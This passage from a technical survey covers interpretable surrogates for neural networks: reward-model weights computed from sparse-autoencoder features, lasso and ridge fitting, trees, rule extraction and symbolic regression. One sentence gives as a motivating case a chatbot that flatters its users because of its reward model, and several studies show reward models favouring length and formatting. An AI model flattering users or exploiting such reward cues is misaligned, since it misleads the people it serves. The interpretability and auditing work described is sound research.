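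In *reward-lens*, Nadaf (2026) gives the formula for reward models and calls $w_r\cdot d_j$ a feature's reward alignment. In ArmoRM, one of the two reward models Nadaf tested, a feature's true weight changes from prompt to prompt because the model scores 19 separate objectives and mixes them in proportions that depend on the prompt. The average direction that Nadaf's software uses by default is therefore an approximation for this model.

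*SteerRM* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026) measured how large the remainder is in a real reward model by replacing the activations at one layer with the SAE's reconstruction, running the later layers as usual, and recording how much the reward changed. The test used a Skywork reward model built on Llama-3.1-8B and public SAEs with 131,072 features, which other researchers had trained on the original Llama model. In the first ten of the reward model's 32 layers, the reward changed by 0.65 to 1.14 on average. Beyond those layers, the change became erratic and the reconstruction error grew by orders of magnitude.

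In Nadaf's measurements on a later version of the same reward model, the average gap between the scores of the two answers in a pair was 4.5 for pairs that test correctness and 9.4 for pairs that test safety. A shift of about 1 rarely matters when the gap is 9, but it can reverse a close decision. This comparison is rough because the two studies used different texts and the shifts for the two answers may partly cancel or add up.

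The layers where Sun and colleagues found the reconstructions unusable include the last one, which the formula uses. They suggest that training the reward model changed its later layers too much for SAEs trained on the original model to work there. But they also report that the SAEs had nearly the same reconstruction error on both models, which seems to count against that explanation. Whatever the cause, anyone who wants calculated weights should probably train an SAE on the reward model's own last layer and measure the remainder again.

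Sun and colleagues needed usable reconstructions because their method edits them. They wrote 500 pairs of answers with identical wording, one version with Markdown formatting (headings, bold type, lists) and one without. They looked for features whose value rose strongly and consistently with formatting, and set the top ten to zero while six reward models scored answers. Accuracy rose by 7.3 percentage points on average on benchmark items where the wrong answer has the better formatting, and fell by 5.1 points where the correct answer does. Since the comparison is with the unmodified reward models, these figures combine the effects of removing ten features and of reconstruction error.

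Sun and colleagues also removed the ten features they had found in the Skywork model from the other five models. In the Tulu reward model, this cut accuracy on the easy items from 91.9% to 54.2%, while removing Tulu's own top ten had cut it only to 86.4%. They conclude that these models share formatting features but rely on them to different degrees. Two reward models can therefore share an SAE and its labels, but each needs its own surrogate weights.

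### Features from earlier layers

The formula $w\cdot d_j$ works only for SAE features computed from the exact activation that the last step uses, at the same token and without pooling or binarizing. It doesn't work for probe scores, even from that activation, because a handful of probes has no decoder and cannot rebuild the activation. For probe scores and all other features, the builder has to fit the weights.

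Features from an earlier layer are the most common such case. Attention and other nonlinear steps lie between those features and the output, so no fixed weight describes a feature's effect on every input. One could still compute $w\cdot d_j$ for an early feature, but it would capture only the feature's direct effect and omit how later layers respond to it. The token lists that Liu and Deng read from decoder directions have the same limitation.

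That omission can be large. Nadaf applied $w_r$ to the activations after each layer, for about 695 pairs of answers, and found the depth at which the gap between the answers first reached half its final size. On average, this happened 90% to 93% of the way through the Skywork model, depending on the type of pair, and 64% to 78% of the way through ArmoRM. Weights calculated at the middle layer of either model would miss most of the preference.

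Nadaf also ranked the blocks that make up each layer by how much each block's output adds to the reward along $w_r$, and again by how much the reward changes after swapping that block's activations between the two answers. The rank correlation between the two was −0.26 for Skywork and −0.03 for ArmoRM, so the first ranking did not predict the second. These are whole blocks, not SAE features, but the same reasoning applies to a feature from an early layer, because later layers can compensate for or amplify a change to it, and its direct contribution to the reward does not measure that effect.

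### Fitting the weights by regression

To fit the weights, the builder runs the network on $n$ inputs, records the features and the logit $f(x_i)$ for each, and solves

$$\min_{\beta_0,\,\beta}\;\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big(f(x_i)-\beta_0-\sum_j\beta_j z_j(x_i)\Big)^2+\mu\sum_j|\beta_j|.$$

This version, with an $L_1$ penalty, is called the lasso. Ridge regression uses an $L_2$ penalty instead, replacing the last term with $\mu\sum_j\beta_j^2$. For a reward model, the builder can regress the gap between two answers on the differences between their feature values, with no constant $\beta_0$. Logits make better targets than probabilities because probabilities flatten out near 0 and 1, which hides a feature's effect on confident decisions. If only the network's chosen class is available, the builder can fit a logistic regression to that class instead of minimizing squared error.

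Some penalty is unavoidable when a dictionary has 16,000 features and the builder has 5,000 inputs, because many different sets of weights would then typically fit the data perfectly. The two penalties choose among them differently. Suppose the features are uncorrelated and rescaled to have a variance of 1, and regression without a penalty would give the weights 2, −1 and 0.4. Then the solutions are

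$$\beta_j^{L_1} = \mathrm{sign}(b_j)\,\max\big(|b_j| - \tfrac{\mu}{2},\,0\big), \qquad \beta_j^{L_2} = \frac{b_j}{1+\mu},$$

where $b_j$ is the weight without a penalty. With $\mu = 1$, the $L_1$ penalty moves every weight 0.5 closer to zero and stops there, which leaves 1.5, −0.5 and 0. The $L_2$ penalty halves every weight, giving 1, −0.5 and 0.2. The lasso drops the third feature, while ridge regression keeps all three.

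An $L_1$ penalty is therefore the natural choice when a person has to read the result. The usual procedure is to fit the surrogate at several values of $\mu$, and for each one count the nonzero weights and measure the error on held-out inputs. If the error hardly rises as the count falls from 200 to 15, the 15 features are a fair summary. If it rises steeply, the network's output isn't a short sum of these features, and a short list would make it look simpler than it is. The $L_1$ penalty also shrinks the remaining weights, as it shrank 2 to 1.5 above, so the builder should refit the chosen features with little or no penalty before reporting their weights.

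The penalty can remove rare features even when they have large effects. Suppose one feature adds 3 to the logit but occurs in one input in a thousand, and another adds 0.2 and occurs in half of them. After the builder rescales both to a variance of 1, their weights are about 0.095 and 0.1. As $\mu$ rises, the rare feature drops out first, and it would drop out even sooner without the rescaling. An auditor would usually care more about the rare feature, since auditors typically look for unwanted cues that decide a few cases outright. One remedy is to add extra inputs with rare features to the fitting set and disclose this when reporting the fit.

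The inputs used to select the features shouldn't also be used to judge the result. In *Reward-Informed Sparse Autoencoders and the Solution-Completeness Confound*, Nagilla, Manta and colleagues (2026) trained an SAE with 16,384 features on 1,000 high-reward answers and 1,000 low-reward ones. They measured how cleanly the two groups separated, on a scale from 0 (no separation) to 1 (perfect separation). The score was 0.005 with all the features. When they kept only the features that individually separated the groups, the score for the same 2,000 answers rose to 0.79. A general-purpose SAE that had never been trained on these answers scored 0.02 after the same steps, and they attribute the 0.79 to in-sample fitting.

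The high-reward and low-reward responses differed mostly in whether they were finished. 99% of the high-reward responses had a boxed final answer, compared with 69% of the low-reward ones. A classifier that used only the response's length, the presence of the box and whether the reasoning section had been closed reached an AUC of 0.70. A feature that seems to detect sound reasoning could therefore get a large positive weight by detecting finished responses. A builder can check for this by adding length and completeness to the regression as inputs and seeing whether the feature keeps its weight.

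Fitted weights can differ from calculated ones even at the last layer, where both are available. Suppose that in the worked example the remainder is −0.4 whenever feature 3 is 0.5, and zero when feature 3 is inactive. Regression will then lower the weight of feature 3 from 0.4 to −0.4. The contributions become 2, −0.5 and −0.2, which add up to the correct 1.3. This improves fidelity, but feature 3 now appears to lower the logit, when it actually raises the logit and something the SAE missed lowers it. When both sets of weights are available, any feature whose weight has a different sign in each is worth checking.

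### Correlated features

Regression estimates a feature's weight by comparing inputs on which that feature varies while the others stay the same. If two features nearly always occur together, few inputs allow the comparison. For two features with correlation $\rho$, the variance of each estimated weight grows by the factor

$$\frac{1}{1-\rho^2}.$$

At $\rho = 0.95$ the factor is about 10, so the margin of error is about three times as wide as for uncorrelated features. At $\rho = 0.99$ it is about seven times as wide.

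In the extreme case, two features are identical and together add 2 to the logit. Weights of 2 and 0 then fit as well as 1 and 1, or 5 and −3. An $L_2$ penalty picks 1 and 1 because they have the smallest sum of squares. An $L_1$ penalty (lasso) rules out 5 and −3 but is the same for 2 and 0, 1 and 1, or 0 and 2, so when features are nearly identical, small random variations in the data determine which one keeps a nonzero weight. Readers of a short lasso list may wrongly assume that the network ignores every feature missing from it.

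Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026), in *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, ran into this problem with a very small dictionary. For each of two collections of human preferences, they trained reward models on 25 random subsets. They compared how well the models predicted which of two answers people preferred when that pair was in the training data and when it was not. A large difference means the models had memorized the pair. To describe the memorized pairs, they trained an SAE with 32 features, about four active at a time, on the difference between the two answers' embeddings (the vectors a language model assigns to them).

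They found "substantial multi-collinearity" among the 32 features, which led to nearly identical descriptions. Adding a second training goal, which rewarded features for distinguishing memorized pairs from others, made the features more useful but did not remove the overlap. The final list for one collection still includes "written as narrative paragraphs, not a list" and "written as continuous prose, not a list", along with several features for the opposite style. The result shows that features can overlap even in a small dictionary. It can't show how common the problem is in a large dictionary trained on a reward model, because there were only 32 features and the embeddings came from the language model that the reward models started from.

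Another part of their study suggests a remedy. Verhoeven and colleagues described each answer with 84 chosen features, such as its length, politeness and emotional tone, and added information about the users and the models that wrote the answers. They trained a small neural network to predict from these how well the reward models would handle each pair, and split each prediction into contributions from each feature. Before comparing importance, they summed the contributions within each group of related features, so that overlapping measures of length, for example, counted as one. Summing contributions this way also works for a linear surrogate. If ten features respond to lists, their summed contribution is usually much more stable than any of the ten weights.

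The grouped results also suggest that a surrogate for a reward model should include answer length as a feature. In both collections, the length and complexity of the answers had about twice as much influence on predictions for unseen pairs as for pairs in the training data. Verhoeven and colleagues conclude that reward models rely more on simple cues such as length when the input is unfamiliar. If the surrogate leaves length out, its effect may be spread over the weights of features that correlate with it.

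It also helps to refit the surrogate many times on random resamples of the inputs and report how often each feature is selected and how much its weight varies. This shows readers which weights not to take literally. It can't determine which of two inseparable features the network uses, because surrogates with quite different weights can fit equally well.

Calculated weights avoid this instability because $w\cdot d_j$ doesn't depend on any data. The contributions can still be somewhat arbitrary when decoder directions overlap. In the worked example, direction 3 is a mixture of the other two, so the feature values 1.3, 0.9 and 0 rebuild the same activation, (1.3, 0.9), as the values 1, 0.5 and 0.5. With the first set of values, the contributions would be 2.6, −0.9 and 0. The total is still 1.7, but the explanation is different, and which one we get depends on how the SAE's encoder divides the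 activation among its features.

### Weights of plus or minus one

*SAFER* avoids regression entirely. The study trained reward models on about 102,000 pairs of answers from two safety datasets and trained an SAE on activations three-quarters of the way through the network. For each feature, it added up the activations over all the preferred answers, $a_j^+$, and over all the rejected ones, $a_j^-$, and computed

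$$s_j = \frac{a_j^+ - a_j^-}{a_j^+ + a_j^- + C},$$

where the constant $C$, the average of $a_j^+ + a_j^-$ over all features, keeps rare features from getting extreme scores. The language model GPT-4o then rated how relevant the top features were to safety on a scale from 1 to 5, and the study kept the 32 that received a 5. An answer's safety score is the sum of the features with positive $s_j$ minus the sum of those with negative $s_j$, divided by the answer's length in tokens.

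This is a linear readout in which every weight is 1, −1 or 0. Each sign depends on only one feature, so correlated features can't flip it. But correlated features are counted separately, so five features for the same kind of refusal carry five times the weight of one. The signs come from which answers people preferred, not from the reward model's scores. The readout was built to rank training pairs by how strongly they favor safe answers, and the study doesn't test whether it reproduces the reward. It is better seen as a way to find candidate features than as a surrogate.

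The top feature in *SAFER* shows why the sign of a feature's weight should be estimated rather than inferred from its label. GPT-4o described the feature as capturing content that engages in or promotes harmful, explicit or discriminatory material, which suggests a negative weight. Its reported score is +0.59. Unless that figure is an absolute value, the feature was more active in the preferred answers and counts toward safety in the readout. This may be because refusals often name the harm they refuse to help with.

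### Building the linear readout into the model

A developer who is still designing a reward model has another option, which is to make the model itself linear in its features. *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* presents such a design, called SARM. Its developers first trained an SAE on activations from the middle layer of a Llama 3 model, using only the last token of each sentence, because they wanted features for the meaning of whole passages. Then they removed all the later layers and attached the SAE's encoder to the middle layer, followed by a weighted sum:

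$$r(x,y) = \sum_j w_j z_j.$$

They froze the encoder and trained both the weights $w_j$ and the layers below the encoder on about 80,000 human preference pairs. The finished model doesn't use the SAE's decoder. Its reward depends only on the features, so there is no remainder.

The larger version of SARM, with about 4 billion parameters, scored 73.6 on RewardBench 2, a standard test of reward models. Skywork-Llama-8B, an ordinary reward model with 7.5 billion parameters, scored 71.8. SARM's score fell to 68.4 when a random layer of the same size replaced the trained encoder, and to 71.5 with an SAE trained on every token. These results suggest that a linear readout over SAE features need not reduce accuracy. A more direct test would compare SARM with an ordinary reward head on the same shortened network.

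The developers also tested variations of the design on a smaller, 28-layer Llama model. The encoder's layer mattered most, with the score rising from 36.2 at layer 7 to 53.6 at layer 10, 62.5 at layer 14 and 64.2 at layer 21. Quadrupling the dictionary size or raising the number of active features from 48 to 240 changed the score by less than two points. A plausible explanation is that the early layers have not yet computed the information needed to judge quality, and a weighted sum of features can't replace the computation done in later layers.

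SARM's weights mostly have the desired signs. A feature labeled as calculations and programming has the weight $+8.0 \times 10^{-4}$, and one for harmful actions and advice has $-8.8 \times 10^{-4}$. Multiplying the weight of one safety feature by a constant raised the rewards of safe answers to safety questions and barely changed other rewards. The linear form guarantees part of this result, because changing a feature's weight can only affect answers on which that feature is active. The experiment therefore mainly tests how specific the feature is to safe answers.

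Such a model is sparse in a different sense from a lasso surrogate. SARM has no penalty on its weights, so tens of thousands of them can be nonzero, but only a limited number of features are active for any one answer (192 in the larger version). That is still far more than most people would read. A lasso surrogate with 15 nonzero weights gives the reader one short list of features for all answers, but it only approximates the reward.

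More importantly, the two methods' weights describe different models. A surrogate fitted afterwards describes an existing reward model, with errors that the builder can measure. SARM's weights describe SARM exactly, but they are not evidence about any other reward model, even one trained on the same preferences. If a company has already used a reward model to train a chatbot and wants to know why the chatbot flatters its users, it needs a surrogate for that reward model. Replacing that reward model with SARM would help only with chatbots trained later.

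SARM's weights are exact, but its features still have problems. The feature labeled "ethical considerations" is active on a polite offer to answer further questions, so part of its positive weight may reward courtesy. The features also overlap. A sentence about making a program easier to maintain is a listed example for both the "calculations and programming" feature and the "general advice" feature (weight $+7.6 \times 10^{-4}$). The arithmetic behind that sentence's reward is exact, but how the credit divides between programming and advice depends on the SAE and the training run.

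## Fitting a tree, rule list or formula

A weighted sum gives a feature the same effect on every input, but a network may treat a feature differently depending on what else is present. Suppose that a network gives an article a Sport score of 4 if it has sports vocabulary and no agency mark, and 0 otherwise. Let $A$ be 1 if the article has sports vocabulary and $B$ be 1 if it has the mark, and let all four combinations be equally common. The weighted sum with the smallest squared error is then

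$$1 + 2A - 2B.$$

The weighted sum gives 3 where the network gives 4, and 1, −1 and 1 where the network gives 0, so it is off by 1 every time. A cutoff at 2 would still put every article in the right class, which is why a weighted sum could reproduce the simplified news classifier. But it misleads as an explanation of the score, because it implies that the mark lowers every article's score by 2 points. The mark actually lowers a sport report's score by 4 points and has no effect on other articles.

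In other cases a weighted sum gets even the classes wrong. Take a network that judges the phrases "good", "not good", "bad" and "not bad" correctly. Let $A$ be 1 for "good" and 0 for "bad", and let $B$ be 1 if "not" comes first. The network answers "positive" when exactly one of the two is 1. A weighted sum that is above zero for positive phrases and below zero for negative ones would need

$$\beta_0+\beta_A>0,\quad \beta_0+\beta_B>0,\quad \beta_0<0,\quad \beta_0+\beta_A+\beta_B<0.$$

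Adding the first two conditions gives $2\beta_0+\beta_A+\beta_B>0$, and adding the last two gives the opposite, so no such weights exist.

Thresholds are also hard for a weighted sum to represent. Suppose a network classifies every article with an agency mark as World, however strong its sports vocabulary. A weighted sum then needs a weight on the mark that outweighs the strongest sports vocabulary that will ever occur, while a tree only needs to test whether the mark is there. Adding products such as $A \times B$ as extra features could fix the weighted sum, but a dictionary of 16,000 features has about 128 million pairs. The algorithms that fit trees, rule lists and formulas search for the useful combinations instead.

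### Growing a tree on the network's outputs

To grow a decision tree, the builder records each input's feature values and labels the input with the network's output. The algorithm starts with all the inputs in one group and looks for the single test that best separates the labels. A common measure of how mixed a group is, and the one used below, is its entropy,

$$H = -\sum_c p_c \log_2 p_c,$$

where $p_c$ is the share of the group with output $c$. Entropy is 0 when all the outputs agree, and 1 when two outputs are equally common. In the simplified news classifier, the network labels 40 articles Sport and 60 World, which gives an entropy of 0.97. There are two possible first tests:

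| First test | Articles with the feature | Articles without it | Average entropy afterwards | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sports vocabulary | 40 Sport, 10 World | 50 World | 0.36 | 0.61 |
| Agency mark | 40 World | 40 Sport, 20 World | 0.55 | 0.42 |

The algorithm picks sports vocabulary because that split reduces entropy more. It then repeats the search within each group that is still mixed, which here is only the 50 articles with sports vocabulary. The agency mark separates these perfectly, giving the two-split tree described earlier.

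For a feature with graded values, the algorithm sorts the values and tries a threshold between each adjacent pair. Most SAE features are zero on most inputs, so the chosen threshold is often just above zero and effectively tests whether the feature is active.

The finished tree also gives a rule list: if an article has no sports vocabulary, answer World; otherwise, if it has an agency mark, answer World; otherwise, answer Sport. Each rule applies only when no earlier rule did, so a reader who looks at a later rule alone will misread it.

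Without a limit, the algorithm keeps splitting until every group is pure, which means it ends up fitting noise in the sample. Practitioners therefore limit the depth or require a minimum number of inputs in each final group (a leaf). The number of inputs per leaf falls quickly with depth. A tree with seven levels of tests can have 128 leaves, so 5,000 inputs would average about 39 per leaf. TREPAN solved this by generating new examples for branches that had few, but that is harder with learned features, because an arbitrary combination of feature values may not correspond to any real text or image.

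Choosing one test at a time can miss features that are useful only in combination. In the "not bad" example, with all four phrases equally common, neither feature alone reduces the entropy, so an algorithm that stops when no test helps will stop before making any split. Methods that search over whole trees avoid this problem but take far longer. Like the lasso, trees are also unstable when two features are nearly identical, and a different first test can change everything below it.

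### CME, an early version of the whole method

Kazhdan and colleagues combined probes with a fitted readout in CME (concept-based model extraction). CME first trains a probe for every concept at every layer of the target network, then keeps the probe with the lowest error for each concept. A simple concept can therefore come from an early layer and a complex one from a late layer. CME then runs the chosen probes on all the training images and fits a decision tree or a logistic regression to predict the network's outputs from the probes' predictions.

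They first tried CME on dSprites, a set of generated images of white shapes that vary in shape, scale, rotation and position. One network learned to name the shape, and another to name which of 18 combinations of shape and scale an image showed. CME needed concept labels for only 100 images. Its probes accurately read the concepts that each task required, but read the others poorly. The surrogates matched the networks on 100% of test images in the first task and 99.3% in the second. The extracted trees split on shape in the first task and on shape and scale in the second. Net2Vec, an earlier method that reads concepts from one convolutional layer, reached only 24.5% and 38.3%.

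On these two tasks, both networks classified every test image correctly, so their outputs matched the true labels. A surrogate could therefore score highly by solving the task without explaining the network. The better evidence about the networks is that concepts irrelevant to a task were hard to read from their activations.

In the second, harder test, Kazhdan and colleagues took a network that identifies 200 bird species from photographs with 82.7% accuracy, and described each photograph with 112 yes-or-no concepts such as wing color and beak shape. The surrogate matched the network on only 74.4% of test images.

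They concluded that the bird network does not decide by the named concepts alone. For comparison, they used a concept bottleneck model, which first predicts the concepts and then decides from those predictions alone. It predicted the concepts better than CME's probes did (an average F1 of 92%, against 86.3%), but it identified only 75.7% of the birds and agreed with the bird network on 77.5%. They argued that if a model trained to get the most out of these concepts does worse than the bird network, the network must also be using something else.

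Their own measurements also support a different explanation, which is that the probes were too weak. An average score per concept hides how errors spread over images. If probes for shape and scale are each right 90% of the time but fail on different images, 20% of the images have an error. To measure this, they introduced the misprediction overlap, the share of $N$ test images with at least $m$ concepts wrong:

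$$\mathrm{MPO}(m) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\big[\text{number of wrong concepts in image } i \ge m\big].$$

For CME's probes on the birds, $\mathrm{MPO}(4)$ was 0.25, so a quarter of the images had four or more wrong concepts. Plots of the bird network's activations showed images with and without a concept partly mixed together even in late layers, and the paper acknowledges that its probes would make mistakes there. The list of concepts was good enough, since a logistic regression on the true concept values identified 96.4% of the birds, and over 96% with only the 32 most important concepts.

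The comparison with the bottleneck model is inconclusive because that model was trained to predict the true species, not to imitate the bird network. The network might also decide by the same concepts but represent them in finer detail than yes or no, which would give it more information than the surrogate has. The surrogate was right on 70.8% of the images but agreed with the network on 74.4%, so both gave the same wrong species on at least 3.6% of the images, or about a fifth of the network's mistakes. This suggests that the surrogate captured something specific to the network, although two independent models could also confuse the same lookalike birds.

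Better probes would help decide between the two readings. If the concept errors fell and fidelity rose with them, the probes were at fault. If the errors fell but fidelity stayed near 74%, the paper's conclusion would be much stronger. For now, a low score shows that this combination of concepts, probes and readout fails to reproduce the network, but not which part failed.

### How much a reader has to read

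The usual argument for a tree is that people can follow it. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *ConceptTree*, put numbers on this for a robot arm that does kitchen tasks. At each step, a model chooses the next skill, such as opening the microwave, from 11 to 21 concepts read from a camera image. They fitted both a decision tree and a sparse linear model to the same concepts. Both learned from an expert's choices, so neither is a surrogate for a network, but the comparison of size carries over:

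| Task | Tests in the whole tree | Tests per decision | Nonzero weights in the linear model | Nonzero weights per skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fruits and snacks | 8 | 3.2 | 143 | 15.7 |
| Heating bread | 13 | 3.8 | 96 | 19.0 |
| Cola | 18 | 4.1 | 119 | 17.3 |
| Coffee | 55 | 5.8 | 152 | 18.7 |

Explaining a single decision takes three to six tests with a tree, but 16 to 19 weights with a linear model for the chosen skill alone. A whole tree has 8 to 55 tests, and a whole linear model has 96 to 152 weights. The tree is shorter in both comparisons, but few people could keep all 55 tests of the coffee tree in mind.

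When Wen and colleagues kept only the linear model's most important concepts and masked the rest, it needed 7 concepts to recover its performance on the easiest task, about 12 for cola and 15 for coffee. It might have needed fewer if they had refitted the remaining weights after each cut, as a builder normally would. The tree was shorter but lost little accuracy here. With the previous step's concepts included, it got further than the linear model before its first wrong choice on three of the four tasks, and slightly less far on the easiest one.

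A short path also makes a mistake easy to locate. In one case the bread was already in the microwave, but the tree's output was to open the door instead of closing it. The value of "bread inside microwave" was 0.555, just under the tree's threshold of 0.578, and setting that one value to 1 produced the right action. The example also shows a weakness of thresholds. Values of 0.57 and 0.59 lead down different branches, and a reader who sees only the path can't tell a close call from a clear one. Printing each value next to its threshold fixes that. Because this tree was itself selecting the robot's actions, editing a value showed what the robot would do, whereas the same edit in a surrogate shows only what the surrogate would do.

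### Rules for features inside a language model

Rules can describe when a network's internal features become active, as well as its final output. Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting Rule-Based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers*, did this for attention heads, the parts of a language model that bring information from earlier tokens to the current one. They trained an SAE on the output of every attention head in GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model, and explained each output feature in terms of features from before the attention layer.

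Their rules come from the head's own weights. A head computes how much attention the current token gives to each earlier one, and these amounts add up to 1. It then combines information from the earlier tokens in those proportions. For an output feature with encoder vector $u$, a feature $k$ at an earlier token and a feature $q$ at the current token, two numbers matter:

$$v_k = d_k^{\top} W_V^{\top} u, \qquad s_{qk} = d_q^{\top} W_Q^{\top} W_K\, d_k.$$

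Here $d_k$ and $d_q$ are the decoder directions of features $k$ and $q$, and $W_V$, $W_Q$ and $W_K$ are the head's weight matrices. The value score $v_k$ measures how much feature $k$ raises the output feature when its token receives attention. The attention score $s_{qk}$ measures how strongly feature $q$ directs attention to a token with feature $k$.

If both scores are high, the result is a skip-gram rule: the output feature is active when $k$ occurs somewhere before $q$. For example, one first-layer feature is active on "then" after an earlier "If". An absence rule arises when another feature $k'$ attracts more attention than $k$ but has a negative value score. One feature, for instance, is active at "com" after "://", at the end of a web address, unless "twitter" also appears. The value score of "twitter" is only −0.007, against 0.119 for "://", so "twitter" lowers the feature's activation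 mostly by drawing attention away from "://" and very little directly. Friedman and colleagues also found a few counting rules, such as a feature whose activation tends to rise when the word "games" appears several times.

With 24,576 input features, there are about 600 million possible pairs of $q$ and $k$. To narrow them down, the method takes the 100 features with the highest value scores and, for each, the 100 features with the highest attention scores. It then ranks these 10,000 pairs, either by the product of the two scores or by how much the output feature changes when the pair's attention score changes slightly. A feature's description lists the top pairs and predicts that the feature is active if any of them matches.

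Friedman and colleagues scored each description on the texts that activated the feature most strongly and an equal number of random texts that didn't activate it. They measured precision (the share of predicted activations that were real) and recall (the share of real activations that the rules predicted). Around 100 skip-gram rules described most features fairly well, but descriptions of features in later layers scored lower and needed more rules. A list of 100 rules is far longer than anything in the ConceptTree comparison, even if many of the rules are variants of one idea, such as "vehicle" before "sober" and "truck" before "sober".

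The scoring is lenient, as the paper acknowledges. Random texts are rarely near misses, so a rule that is too broad loses little precision. This matters for absence rules, since more than a quarter of first-layer features have a potential distractor like "twitter", and the share grows in later layers. Between 5% and 25% of the texts that match a skip-gram rule also contain its distractor. In a further test, adding the distractor to the start of a text lowered the feature's activation, and adding it several times lowered it more. A feature's strongest examples also miss these exceptions.

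The method also assumes that a single feature at each token determines what the head does. It fails when several features interact, for instance when the pairing of "If" and "then" increases attention but a large distance between them reduces it. It can also miss a head in which one feature determines where to attend and another determines what to copy. Rules for later layers have a further problem, because they leave out the intervening layers that process each token separately.

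### Searching for a formula

A formula suits outputs that vary smoothly, which a tree can only approximate with many small steps. In symbolic regression, the builder chooses a set of operations, such as addition, multiplication and sine, and a program searches for formulas that fit the data. *SymTorch* (Tan, Soubki and Cranmer, 2026) presents a tool that fits formulas to parts of neural networks using an existing search program called PySR.

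PySR imitates evolution. It starts with several populations of random formulas. In each one, it repeatedly draws a few formulas, usually two, and favors the one with the better combination of accuracy and brevity. It copies the winner and changes the copy by altering, adding or deleting a term or by swapping parts with another formula. Occasionally, it simplifies formulas ($x+x+x$ becomes $3x$), tunes their constants and moves some of them between populations. It also records the most accurate formula found so far at each length.

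A formula's length here means the number of constants, variables and operations in it. *The Physics Behind ML-based Quark-Gluon Taggers* (2025), which fits a formula to the output of a particle-physics classifier, gives the example of $3x + a$, which has a length of five, counting $3$, $x$, $a$, the multiplication and the addition.

The Sport score from the start of this section shows how the choice works. Suppose that the network's scores also vary slightly for reasons unrelated to the two features, which adds 0.05 to every formula's squared error. Using only addition, subtraction and multiplication, the best formulas are:

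| Formula | Length | Squared error | Gain per unit of length |
|---|---|---|---|
| $A$ | 1 | 2.55 | |
| $2A$ | 3 | 2.05 | 0.11 |
| $A(2.5 - B)$ | 5 | 1.175 | 0.28 |
| $4A(1 - B)$ | 7 | 0.05 | 1.58 |

The last column is the score that Tan and colleagues use to pick a formula,

$$\text{score}_j = -\frac{\ln(\text{error}_j/\text{error}_{j-1})}{\text{length}_j-\text{length}_{j-1}},$$

which is high where a little extra length removes a large share of the remaining error. The winner, $4A(1-B)$, is the rule the network follows. The best weighted sum, written as $2(A-B)+1$, is just as long and has an error of 1.05. A formula of length 11 that lowered the error to 0.049 would score only 0.005, so the search would reject it.

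On real networks the choice is less clear. Tan and colleagues fitted formulas to the answers of a small language model, Llama-3.2-1B, on simple arithmetic. For the product of two three-digit numbers, the search found the correct formula, $x_0x_1$, but the score favored

$$x_1\left(x_0 + \frac{1}{1.66 - 31.3\sin x_0}\right).$$

They interpret the extra term as a systematic error in the model's arithmetic. If they are right, the term is useful, because a surrogate should reproduce the model's mistakes. But it is hard to see why a language model would compute the sine of a three-digit number, and the term may just fit irregularities in the sample. A builder can test the interpretation by checking whether the term predicts the model's errors on new multiplications.

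### Why formulas need few variables

The number of possible formulas grows quickly with the number of features. A formula of length 7 with three operations has four places for a feature or a constant. With three kinds of operation to choose from, there are about 11,000 such formulas for 2 features, 160 million for 32 features, and 9 quintillion for 16,000. Many of these are duplicates, such as $A+B$ and $B+A$, but no search can try every formula over a full SAE dictionary. The builder has to shorten the list of features first, for instance with a lasso, which can discard a feature that matters only in combination with another.

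Splitting a network into parts also shrinks the search. Tan and colleagues point out that if an outer and an inner function each have $N$ candidates, searching for both at once requires considering $N^2$ combinations, while fitting them separately requires only $2N$ candidates. With a surrogate over learned features, the probes or the SAE provide the inner function, so the search has to find only the readout.

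Reducing the number of variables can hurt a model's predictions more than fitting a formula does. In another experiment, Tan and colleagues replaced whole layers of Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small language model, with formulas. These layers process each token separately and have far too many inputs for a formula search. Tan and colleagues therefore compressed each layer's inputs to 32 numbers and its outputs to 8, using principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which data varies most, and fitted one formula for each of the 8 outputs. Replacing one layer raised the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, by 0.44. For most numbers of replaced layers, compressing the inputs and outputs but keeping the original layers raised perplexity nearly as much, so most of the loss came from the compression. The aim was a faster model, and the formulas wouldn't explain much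 anyway, because their 32 variables are unnamed mixtures of activations.

Schönfeld, Beucler and colleagues (2026) worked with far fewer variables in *Learning Prognostic Variables for AI Convective Parameterizations via Symbolic Distillation*. They wanted climate models to take recent weather into account when estimating rainfall. Their network compresses the recent past into a few latent variables (internal quantities it learns) and predicts rainfall from these and the current weather. They then looked for equations that describe how each latent variable changes over time, so that a climate model could use the equations instead of the part of the network that compresses the past.

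Before searching for a formula, they trained an ordinary neural network to predict the same changes from the same inputs, because if a flexible network can't predict them, no formula will. On a simplified model of the atmosphere with six latent variables, the network reached an average $R^2$ of 0.935 and a linear equation reached 0.86, which left little room for a nonlinear equation to improve. On rainfall, with four latent variables, the network reached 0.82, the best nonlinear equation 0.65 and a linear one 0.50, so the inputs contained a pattern that the search had failed to express. Compressing further was not a solution, since the latent variables in the simplified atmosphere became less predictable when there were fewer than six.

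This check takes little effort and works for any surrogate. If a large, flexible model fitted to the same features also fails to match the target network, the features lack necessary information. If it succeeds where a tree or formula fails, the readout is too simple. For the bird network, the check would show whether the readout was partly responsible for the 74.4%, but it couldn't distinguish weak probes from a network that doesn't use the concepts.

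Schönfeld and colleagues then adjusted the equations' constants while retraining the rainfall predictor, after which the linear equation did better than the nonlinear one. With the linear equation, the predictor's $R^2$ for rainfall was 0.62, compared with 0.67 for the original network and 0.52 for a network with no memory of past weather. But the retrained equations describe the new system, and no longer the original network's latent variables.

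Formulas can also help with the half of a surrogate that usually stays opaque, the path from the input to a feature. The difficulty is that a network may store a familiar quantity in distorted form, for example as the cube of the energy instead of the energy. Patel and Wetzel (2025), in *Closed-Form Interpretation of Neural Network Latent Spaces with Symbolic Gradients*, get around this by ignoring the feature's value and matching the direction in which it changes fastest. If the feature is $f(x) = \phi(g(x))$, where $g$ is the familiar quantity and $\phi$ is a distortion that never reverses direction, then

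$$\nabla f(x) = \phi'(g(x))\,\nabla g(x).$$

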